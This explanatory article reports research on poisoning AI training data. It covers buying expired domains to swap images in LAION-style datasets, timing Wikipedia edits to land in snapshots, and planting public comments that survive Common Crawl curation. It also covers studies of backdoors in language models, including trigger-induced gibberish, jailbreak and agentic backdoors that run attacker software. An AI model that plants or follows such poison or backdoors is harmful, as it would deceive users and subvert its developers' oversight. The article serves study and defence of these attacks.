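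The researchers looked up every domain name in ten datasets to find out how much of each dataset was for sale. They ran the lookups from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names held by resellers, which are often expensive. They ranked the buyable domains by the number of images per dollar. The table shows six of the datasets, with the number of complete downloads per month that the researchers later observed.

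| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
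| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

At July 2023 domain prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for less than $60 a year.

Older datasets generally have more dead links, but new ones can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Collection took nearly a year, and the domains of some websites collected early on expired before the release.

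### Who still downloads the images

An attacker who buys an expired domain can poison only copies of the dataset downloaded after the purchase. To see whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one, the three with the most images and three chosen at random, and logged requests for a year from August 2022. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so the experiment didn't poison any data.

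The researchers' domains received about 15 million requests each month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers that were not downloading the datasets. The researchers counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset. Many of the addresses that met both conditions also requested the links in the order of the published index. That order is random, so a crawler is unlikely to follow it by accident.

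Carlini and colleagues report more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, since their method misses anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses or downloaded only part of a dataset, which is common for datasets with billions of images. But the log of visits does not show who the downloaders were or whether they trained a model on the data.

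### From a swapped image to a changed model

The researchers tested the effect on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and can then classify a picture by finding the label that fits it best. An attacker could not change the captions, so they looked for links whose existing captions suited the attack. For example, they found 1,000 links on domains they could buy, all with the word "apple" in the caption, and put the same unrelated picture behind each one so that the model would classify that picture as an apple. They did this for ten labels, and the domains cost no more than $1,000 in total. In another ten attacks, they put harmless pictures behind links whose captions LAION had marked as unsafe, to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter block those pictures.

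One model, trained on LAION-400M with all twenty attacks in place, gave the planned label to six of the ten pictures in the first group. The filter blocked nine of the ten in the second. Each attack changed only 0.00025% of the dataset. The success rates are rough because they come from a single training run with ten targets of each kind.

The researchers swapped the images in their own copy of the dataset and trained on the result without further cleaning. That is realistic for a trainer who uses the downloaded images as they are. LAION (2024), the non-profit that maintains the LAION datasets, describes filtering the material before publishing the index. Because the attacker replaces the bakery's tart image after this filtering, the replacement avoids a large part of the preprocessing.

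A trainer who filters again after downloading is harder to attack. The caption test that catches a cat labelled "dog" would probably also catch an unrelated picture labelled "apple", and a deduplication step could reduce a thousand copies of one picture to one. An attacker could vary the copies or disguise their content, but would then need to know or guess which filters the trainer uses. The download tool can also interfere with an attack. About three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains came from *img2dataset*, a free program that, according to its PyPI page, shrinks pictures with area scaling by default. This would defeat an image-scaling attack delivered through a bought domain.

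### An edit that lasts until the snapshot

The other attack needs no lasting control of a website. Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl its live pages, but it publishes snapshots, complete copies of its text that they can use to build training sets. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot copies the page before they do, the bad edit stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues used the term frontrunning poisoning for malicious edits made just before a page is copied.

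In 2022, a snapshot of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying a block of articles in order of their ID numbers, at a pace that hardly changed from one snapshot to the next. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published each start time. An article's turn was therefore predictable:

> expected time = start of this snapshot + (article's time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

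Wikimedia did not publish when it copied each article, but the researchers could infer this from the edits. If a snapshot includes an article's 9 a.m. edit but not its 3 p.m. edit, Wikimedia copied the article between those times. Edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range. The researchers could estimate past copying times this way to within 27 minutes on average, and most of their predictions for the next snapshot were off by at most about another half hour.

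The researchers considered it unethical to vandalize Wikipedia, which made it harder to measure how long a bad edit lasts. They instead searched 18 months of edit records for the phrases editors use when they revert an edit, and assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the preceding edit.

For each article *i*, let *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ be the earliest and latest times at which the program could have copied it, and *e*ᵢ the time of the malicious edit. The researchers estimated the share of edits that would enter the snapshot as:

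> share = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*e*ᵢ ≤ *l*ᵢ] · (1 − *p*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of articles, the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that someone reverts the edit before *u*ᵢ. The edit has to be made before the snapshot, but making it too early gives editors more time to find it. With the best timing, the share was 6.5%.

The formula deliberately underestimates the attacker's chances. If the program copied an article between 9 and 10 a.m., an edit at 9:05 counts as too late, and one at 8:55 counts only if it lasts until 10. An attacker could also repeat an edit after someone reverts it. However, the researchers picked the best timing with hindsight, and nobody could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia in practice, because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks offenders. The figure is better read as the average chance that a single well-timed edit enters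 the snapshot. The inclusion probability, the chance that the edit ends up in a finished training set, is lower because the text must also pass the developer's own curation, which the study did not examine.

Smaller editions of Wikipedia were often easier targets, mainly because a shorter snapshot is easier to predict. In 22 of 35 other languages, attackers could poison a higher share than in English. The median share was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

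### No confirmed case

Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one among the domains with more than ten images, and it belonged to a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, 183 million images had changed by August 2022. They inspected a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious, but they could have missed a small attack on any of the others.

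The U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). CPO Magazine's account of the guidance lists split-view and frontrunning poisoning among methods that malicious actors "have been seen using". The 2023 study does not support that description, since it found no such attack on image datasets and did not search Wikipedia snapshots for one.

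### Hashes and the harmless changes they reject

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from the bytes of a file. Changing even one byte changes the code, and constructing a different file with the same code is impractical. If the maintainer publishes a hash of each original image, the download tool can hash each file it receives and discard any that don't match. This stops split-view poisoning without having to detect which images are poisoned.

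Checking hashes also discards images that a website has merely resized, cropped or saved again in another format. Carlini and colleagues had the 3.3 million images of Conceptual Captions 3M as they were downloaded in 2018. In 2023, websites still served 2.9 million of them, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A trainer who required matching hashes would lose 62% of the images still online and keep a third of the original dataset.

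Checking images against a perceptual hash would keep more of the images, because this kind of hash stays the same when an image changes only slightly. COYO-700M includes such hashes. But attackers can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues did not count perceptual hashes as protection.

A hash also shows only whether a file matches the copy the maintainer hashed. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, so hashes of its images must come from later downloads. If an attacker had already replaced an image by then, the replacement would pass the check and the original would fail it.

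The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, and that three more had appeared without hashes after they first posted their findings.

By the 2024 version of the paper, six datasets had added hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. LAION confirms that it computed hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023 because of the study. It recommends that users move to Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version released in August 2024 that relies on the hashes. LAION also compared the hashes with lists of known child abuse images, which let it remove 2,236 suspect links without opening any of the files.

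People who download a dataset do not necessarily check its published hashes. Carlini and colleagues added a checking option to img2dataset, but PyPI still listed it as off by default in October 2026. The documentation suggests it to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some rejected images are still good. The maintainers of LAION-400M had also made the check optional because, in the researchers' words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". The choice still affects new users. In mid-2026, LAION recorded 4,269 downloads of the index for Re-LAION's English part in one month, though not everyone who downloads the index necessarily fetches the images.

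### Random order and a waiting period

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia snapshots copy articles in random order, so that an attacker could not predict when a given article would be copied. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so if the copying were spread evenly over 24 hours, the snapshot would capture a malicious edit only about a tenth of the time.

That is higher than the 6.5% estimated for the attack, but the 6.5% is a lower bound. In a simpler estimate, the researchers assumed that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour, and about a third of edits last that long. Compared with this simpler estimate, random order cuts the chance of success by roughly two thirds. Random order helps less if the attacker uses several accounts to restore the edit each time someone removes it.

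Their other proposal was to take the snapshot, wait, and apply any corrections made during the wait before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The snapshot would be a day older when released, and Wikimedia would have to decide whose corrections to trust, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. Neither measure does much to protect articles that few people watch or to stop edits that look correct to a human reader.

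Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots, apparently for other reasons. It decided on 12 January 2026 to publish a new set of exports and stop the mid-month snapshots, according to an entry in its public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). By August 2026, Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* offered monthly snapshots and marked the old XML files as deprecated. The stated aim in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* is to guarantee a level of service, and neither tracker entry mentions poisoning, random order or a waiting period.

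An attacker now has one snapshot a month to target instead of two. The new exports come from a stored table of page content, so the 2022 timing pattern may not apply to them. But the old system will keep producing its file of current articles, according to a reply in the task tracker. Some developers may not use the snapshots. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, also supplies single articles on request and a live stream of changes. There is no published schedule that an outsider could use to predict when a developer will stop updating a training set built that way.

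Carlini and colleagues had no comparable remedy for Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which many language-model training sets are built. Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to revert a bad change, and an honest website may completely rewrite a page between crawls. The researchers suggested accepting an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to control many of them but would also exclude anything published on only one.

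## Public comments on their way into a language model's training set

An attacker can add text to many of the pages that Common Crawl copies by posting public comments, without owning the websites. The next time the crawler copies a recipe or a news story, it also copies the comments on that page. Unlike the attackers that Carlini and colleagues studied, an attacker who posts comments across the web does not know which pages a dataset will include. Most of the comments will never reach a training set, so the attacker has to estimate how many to post.

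In July 2026, researchers published HalfLife, a method for estimating how much text planted on a website ends up in a finished training set. They applied it mainly to public comments and, for comparison, to advertisements. They simulated the attacks because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites or their users.

### Three probabilities multiplied together

HalfLife splits the route into three stages and multiplies their probabilities:

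> inclusion probability = P(accepted) × P(captured) × P(kept)

- P(accepted) is the share of web pages that accept content from outsiders.
- P(captured) is the chance that the planted content is still there after a crawler has copied the page and an extractor has pulled out its text.
- P(kept) is the chance that the developer's curation keeps the content.

Each probability is conditional on the content having passed the previous stage. The last two describe the pipeline *g* from the earlier formulas, and P(accepted) describes the attacker's ability to write to the raw data.

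Whether a crawler captures a comment depends partly on how it reads the page. A web server sends HTML, the code a browser uses to build the page, and scripts in that code may then load more material. Common Crawl saves the HTML as sent, without running the scripts. Other crawlers open each page in a browser and save the result.

The researchers set up copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their sample, on their own machines to check that comments reach both kinds of crawler. One test comment was a friendly note about hiking in Patagonia whose writer claimed to be the language model Llama. The comment appeared in both versions of the page and in the extracted text.

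### How Dolma 3 turns pages into training data

P(kept) depends on whose curation the page goes through. The researchers used the pipeline behind Dolma 3, the dataset that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built for its Olmo 3 language models. The institute publishes its code and data, so an outsider can run the same filters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes applying the pipeline to 104 Common Crawl archives from 2013 to 2024. Extracting the text with a program called Resiliparse yielded 252.6 billion documents.

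Simple rules then remove pages that probably contain little useful prose. They reject pages whose addresses contain banned words, pages that are very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols or too much repeated text. The length rules alone removed 40% of the documents. Other rules delete individual lines, such as those with the phrase "items in cart". A classifier drops non-English pages. A last check drops pages with fewer than five sentences and pages where at least a fifth of the sentences look suspicious, for example because they are full of capitalized words.

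Deduplication has three parts. The pipeline first deletes exact copies, which made up two thirds of the remaining documents. It then looks for near-copies by comparing short sequences of tokens:

> similarity = sequences that both documents contain / sequences that at least one contains

Documents with a similarity of about 0.8 or more count as duplicates, and the pipeline keeps the most recently crawled one. If a blog post contains 1,000 different sequences and a new comment adds 60, the old and new copies have a similarity of 1,000/1,060, or 0.94, so the pipeline keeps the copy with the comment. If a moderator deletes the comment before a later crawl, the clean copy replaces the poisoned one. Ettinger and colleagues divided the documents into 32 parts and compared only those in the same part, so both copies can also survive.

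The last part of deduplication removes passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 English words, from inside documents when they occur more than once. It would remove nearly all copies of a long comment pasted onto thousands of pages, but would normally leave a shorter one because the text around it differs from page to page.

Finally, one classifier sorts the documents into 24 topics and another gives each a quality score. The quality classifier was trained with plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones. Within each topic, the pipeline discards the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and samples the rest, using the best pages up to seven times. The table follows the web documents through all of these steps.

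| After this step | Web documents left (billions) | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 | |
| Simple rules and language filter | 38.7 | 15% |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 | 33% |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 | 77% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 | 99% |
| Quality cut and sampling | 3.15 | 33% |

Most of these steps keep or discard a whole page. None treats a visitor's comment differently from the article above it, so whether a comment survives depends largely on the page where the attacker posts it.

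### From one comment to 250 documents

The HalfLife researchers found that 3.4% of pages accept outside content. The crawler and extractor captured 71.9% of the comments on those pages. The three curation filters then kept 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of what reached them, or 5.5% altogether. The inclusion probability is therefore:

> 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Multiplying the measured rates gives about 0.13%, or one attempt in 750. The study's introduction gives 0.15% instead. The next table applies the measured rates to 100,000 attempts.

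| Stage | Attempts still alive |
|---|---|
| Pages tried | 100,000 |
| Page accepts outside content | 3,400 |
| Crawler and extractor capture the comment | 2,445 |
| After the first curation filter | 704 |
| After the second | 284 |
| After the third | 134 |

The researchers set the attacker's goal at 250 documents, the number that *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found could plant a backdoor. Dividing 250 by the inclusion probability gives roughly 190,000 pages.

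That number describes an attacker who tries pages at random, and 96.6% of those pages have nowhere to post. A person or a program can see whether a page takes comments before trying to post one. Leaving out P(accepted) gives a better idea of the work involved:

> 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 pages

An attacker has plenty of pages to choose from. The crawl that the researchers sampled holds 2.16 billion pages (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025, *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*), and Common Crawl announced another of the same size in October 2026. If 3.4% of the sampled crawl's pages accept comments, about 73 million do, and the attacker needs fewer than one in ten thousand of those.

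Unlike the Wikipedia attack, this one does not require precise timing. A comment that nobody deletes can stay up for years, through several crawls. But Common Crawl does not return to every page it has visited, so an attacker cannot be sure that a given page will be crawled again. About 36% of the addresses in the December 2025 crawl were new to Common Crawl.

Both page counts are averages, so an attacker who posted on exactly 6,300 pages would fall short of 250 about half the time. If every comment had the same independent chance, posting on around 7,000 pages would give the attacker about a 95% chance of reaching 250. Real comments are unlikely to be independent, because a spam filter that flags one comment from a campaign may well flag the others, and the attacker could lose nearly all of them.

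### Accounts, spam filters and other pipelines

The 3.4% is the weakest number in the estimate, because a page that displays comments may not accept them from strangers. In a breakdown by platform, the researchers counted 372,883 pages with a comment system, of which only 84,429 (23%) let visitors post without an account. If the 3.4% includes pages that require an account, and the attacker has none, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03%. The attacker would then have to try more than 800,000 random pages, or about 28,000 pages with comments.

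It is unclear whether that correction is needed. The breakdown covers 100 files of the December 2025 crawl. By Vaughan and Nagel's figures, the full crawl has 100,000 files averaging 21,600 pages each, so 100 files should hold about 2.16 million pages. Pages with a comment system would then make up 17% of the total, and pages with an open form 3.9%. Neither share equals 3.4%, so the two counts probably use different samples or definitions. The share with open forms is much closer, which suggests that the 3.4% may already exclude most pages that require an account. Using 3.9% in the formula gives an inclusion probability of 0.15%, which matches the figure in the study's introduction, though this could be a coincidence.

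The researchers did not measure spam protection. They looked for comment forms in saved HTML, which does not show what the server does with a comment after someone submits it. The site may hold it for a moderator, or a spam filter may delete it. The researchers acknowledge that their count may therefore be too high. The WordPress test does not show whether other sites would publish such comments, since the researchers ran the test sites themselves with default settings that allowed anonymous comments.

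If spam protection blocks a fixed 90% of comments, the attacker needs 63,000 pages with comments instead of 6,300. At 99%, the attacker needs 630,000, still less than 1% of the estimated 73 million. Good spam protection would therefore force the attacker to use many more pages, but enough would be available unless it recognized the whole campaign.

P(kept) may also be too high. In Dolma 3, only 1.2% of the extracted documents (3.15 billion of 252.6 billion) contributed text to the final training mix, compared with HalfLife's 5.5%. Some of the difference may be real, because pages with comments are often articles and so less likely to be removed for being too short. The size of the collection also affects the share kept. Ettinger and colleagues removed 24% of their filtered documents as exact copies within a single crawl, and another 43% when they compared all 104 crawls.

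Sampling could account for more of the gap. Discarding the lowest-scoring 40% of documents would leave 60%, but the final mix contains text from only a third of the documents in the pool. The sampler skips many pages that score just above the cutoff. The HalfLife output for one simulated comment counts it as a survivor once it passes the quality threshold, with no later sampling step. This test doesn't account for the pages that the sampler leaves out, or for the repetition of the best pages, which could make a single comment appear in the training data up to seven times.

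Another developer's pipeline could give quite different results, and the differences can start with the extractor. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* documentation lists a mode that keeps only a page's main content, and a separate setting for whether comments count as main content. Trafilatura, another widely used extractor, has a setting that includes or excludes the comments below an article. A developer can keep or remove most comments by changing one option.

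The choice of extractor also affects which pages survive the later filters. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) passed the output of three extractors through the same filtering pipeline, on which Ettinger and colleagues modelled much of theirs. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. A comment may therefore reach one developer's training set but not another's, even if both start from the same crawl and use the same filters.

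Commercial developers may also use their own crawlers, which can visit different pages at different intervals. Some may have a language model rephrase web pages before training, and the poison would have to survive that step too. Dolma 3 keeps only English text, so the estimate does not cover other languages. The researchers suspect that attackers could more easily saturate the data in languages with less text available.

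None of these corrections makes the attack impossible, but they leave the effort it requires very uncertain. Getting 250 documents to survive could take anywhere from several thousand comment pages to several hundred thousand or more, depending on the assumptions about accounts and spam filters. The estimate is more useful for showing where comments get lost than for predicting the size of a real campaign.

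People who own websites can publish text without having to get a comment accepted. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that an audit of Common Crawl found content from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. The operators post on their own pages, so P(accepted) is 1 and no outside moderator can delete the text. The text still has to pass a developer's curation, and a filter could block these sites by address more easily than it could block comments scattered over thousands of unrelated websites.

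### Advertisements that never became text

Advertising looks like an easier way to place text on other people's pages, because automated ad networks let a buyer put material on many sites without asking each owner. The HalfLife researchers studied more than 30 such networks and exchanges. They excluded sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner approves or arranges, because an attacker could not easily place it on a large scale.

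They first examined saved HTML from the same part of Common Crawl as the comments. It contained 1,056,481 ad units, or slots for advertisements, on 330,567 pages. Of these units, 92.9% held only an empty placeholder and code that would request an advertisement when someone opened the page. They could not classify another 6.9%, and 0.15% were image banners without readable text. They found no text advertisements.

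The empty slots were expected because Common Crawl does not run the scripts that fill them. The researchers revisited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that opened each one in a browser, scrolled down and waited for the advertisements to load. Of the 40,746 ad units, 75.9% were then filled with a frame, a separate web page displayed inside the main one. For security reasons, browsers keep a frame from another site separate from the page around it. Visitors can see the advertisement, but its words are not in the page's own code, which is where the crawler gets its text.

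Another 5.6% of the units had text in the main page. The researchers read this text and found that advertisers had written none of it. Two thirds consisted of topic links that Google displays when it has no advertisement for the slot, and the rest was stray code.

In HalfLife's terms, P(captured) was effectively zero, and so was the inclusion probability, no matter how many pages accepted advertisements. This result applies to crawlers that take text from a page's code. A crawler that also opened every frame or read the words in screenshots might capture some advertising.

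### Rewriting comments with feedback from the filters

StingRay, the attack on Android malware detectors, usually failed when the attacker's surrogate lacked most of the real detector's features. An attacker targeting a model trained on Dolma 3 needs no surrogate for the filters, because the real ones are public. The HalfLife researchers tested whether an attacker could use these filters to write comments that survive more often.

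They had GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, play the part of the attacker. It received goals of three kinds: spreading a false claim, such as that raw pork is safe to eat; making a damaging claim about a public figure; and confusing a future model about its own name or maker. For each goal, the experiment went through the following loop:

1. GPT-4.1 wrote a comment that carried the message and was meant to pass the quality filters.
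2. The researchers inserted the comment into a simulated web page.
3. They ran the page through text extraction, the simple rules, deduplication and quality filtering.
4. They checked whether the comment was still there at the end.
5. GPT-4.1 used the results of earlier rounds to write a better version.

The extra rounds did not significantly raise the survival rate. This was not because the filters caught the false claims, since no step in the pipeline checks whether a claim is true. The classifier measures how closely text resembles its good examples. One comment that survived claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Its quality score was about 0.003, well above the threshold of about 0.00001 for its topic, education and jobs.

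The probable reason for the lack of improvement is that the filters judge whole pages. Dolma 3's quality classifier uses fastText, a simple method that represents a document by averaging over its words. If a 50-word comment appears below a 950-word article, the average is:

> page = 0.95 × article + 0.05 × comment

Rewriting the comment changes only the last term, which has a weight of 5%, so it is unlikely to affect whether the page passes if the article is well above or well below the threshold. The same is true of most of the simple rules, since a polite, well-written comment cannot make up for a page full of symbols or repeated text. Wording should matter more on a short page with a long comment, or on a page close to the threshold.

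The experiment's later rounds measured only the added value of feedback, since GPT-4.1 already had instructions to get past quality filters when it wrote its first version. Knowledge of the pipeline could still help an attacker. Someone who knew nothing about curation might have started with something much worse, such as a string of random symbols. Knowing how crawlers read a page is also useful, because an attacker who knew this would not waste money on advertisements.

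The loop also changed only the comment, though knowledge of the pipeline should help more with choosing the page. The makers of open datasets publish the documents they keep, so an outsider can see what kinds of pages passed the filters. In the ideal case, every page the attacker chose would pass curation again, and at the capture rate of 71.9%, about 350 pages would be enough for 250 poisoned documents. An attacker who picks at random among pages with comments would need 6,300. A real attacker would need more than 350, because pages change and a new dataset may use new filters. The researchers note that attackers could choose their targets strategically, and that makers of open datasets reveal more to them than other developers do, but they leave open how much this would help.

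## What poison does once a language model trains on it

The HalfLife estimate assumed that an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents, based on work by Souly and colleagues. They put poisoned documents directly into training sets and measured what the models learned, but they tested only a few simple behaviours. Whether 250 surviving comments would change a model depends on what the comments are meant to teach it and how much of that remains after the rest of its training.

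Developers use web text mostly in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token. In post-training, the model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, usually from examples that the developer has selected and outsiders cannot access.

### Gibberish after a trigger

The main backdoor in the 2025 study makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless on any input with the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

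Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much data. Three random seeds for each combination brought the total to 72 models.

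The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 100 means the average token had a probability of roughly 1%. For 300 test passages, they compared the perplexity of the model's continuations with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while continuations without the trigger stayed coherent.

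The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poison rate fell by a factor of 22 with no clear loss of effect. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the extra clean data.

A second experiment used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers resumed its training from a saved copy and taught it to switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Similar-looking phrases rarely triggered the switch to German.

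The researchers chose both behaviours partly because they can be measured during pretraining. This isn't possible for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because a model without safety training will continue a harmful text even without the backdoor.

### What post-training removes

Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they had too few runs to explain the differences. They then trained Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%.

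These examples directly trained the models not to answer in German. A developer who did not know about the backdoor would have no reason to do that, although ordinary safety training does directly train models not to give harmful answers. The models with the gibberish backdoor, including the largest, had no post-training.

In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) put poisoned models through more realistic post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations and applied direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They tested four attack goals separately, each at a poison rate of 0.1%.

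| Goal | Intended behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
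| Belief manipulation | Favour one product, or state a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the planted answer |

The jailbreaking trigger still had an effect, but it often made the answers incoherent. The models had received only about 5% of the pretraining of the open model they copied, and Zhang and colleagues thought the models might be too weak to learn a more complicated backdoor.

The attacker in this study did not know the model's architecture, tokenizer or post-training data. The poison imitated chatbot conversations in the formats of five existing models, none of which matched the finished model's format. For denial of service, a poison rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still survived post-training at 0.001%, or one million poisoned tokens.

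### Brand preferences before and after instruction tuning

Belief manipulation needs no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about the subject. It is also closest to what an attacker might spread through public comments. The HalfLife paper, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), tested belief manipulation with three brand pairs from the 2024 study: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna.

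For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first brand. One answer recommends Citroen for rural driving because its cars are more comfortable on rough ground. They used 40 of these texts as poison and kept the other 20 for testing. A model counted as favouring Citroen if it gave the planted answer a higher probability than the same answer with the brand names swapped. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

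The researchers trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety examples, a step called instruction tuning. The table shows how many percentage points higher each poisoned model scored than a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
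|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model shifted by 19.0 points before instruction tuning and 2.6 after. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The test had 20 questions for each of three brand pairs, so 2.6 points is only one or two answers out of sixty and could easily be chance. The scores also compare the probabilities of prepared answers rather than checking what the models would write.

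Graf and colleagues tried three formats at the 0.1% rate. One labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", another used "Q" and "A", and the third had no labels. All three shifted the largest model by 18 to 19 points before tuning, and by 2.6, 2.2 and −0.3 points respectively afterwards. Text without labels looks most like an ordinary comment and is the hardest to filter out, but its effect on the largest model disappeared after tuning.

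The poison's effect persisted much less than Zhang and colleagues reported for the same kind of attack on models up to five times as large. They used 100 comparisons instead of three, and different post-training data. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

### A backdoor that larger models kept

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite pattern with model size. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. This included reinforcement learning, in which the agents practised tasks and a program checked the results. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and runs the attacker's software.

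One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table shows, for a poison rate of 0.1%, the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Path with company name | Rare string |
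|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt would be lower. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, and without the trigger they produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

These results came from poison written as plain prose. When the poison was written as conversations, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on only 3.2% of prompts with the company path and on none with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a pattern of response but may not overwrite what the model has learned as a fact. The brand experiment did not show the same advantage for plain text, though even its unlabelled texts were questions with answers.

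Another difference between the two studies is that Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of clean and poisoned data, whereas the larger models in the brand experiment trained on more of both. The difference in planted behaviours may matter more, because instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, but clean examples without the trigger do little to remove a response to that trigger. Hu and colleagues also hypothesise that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training.

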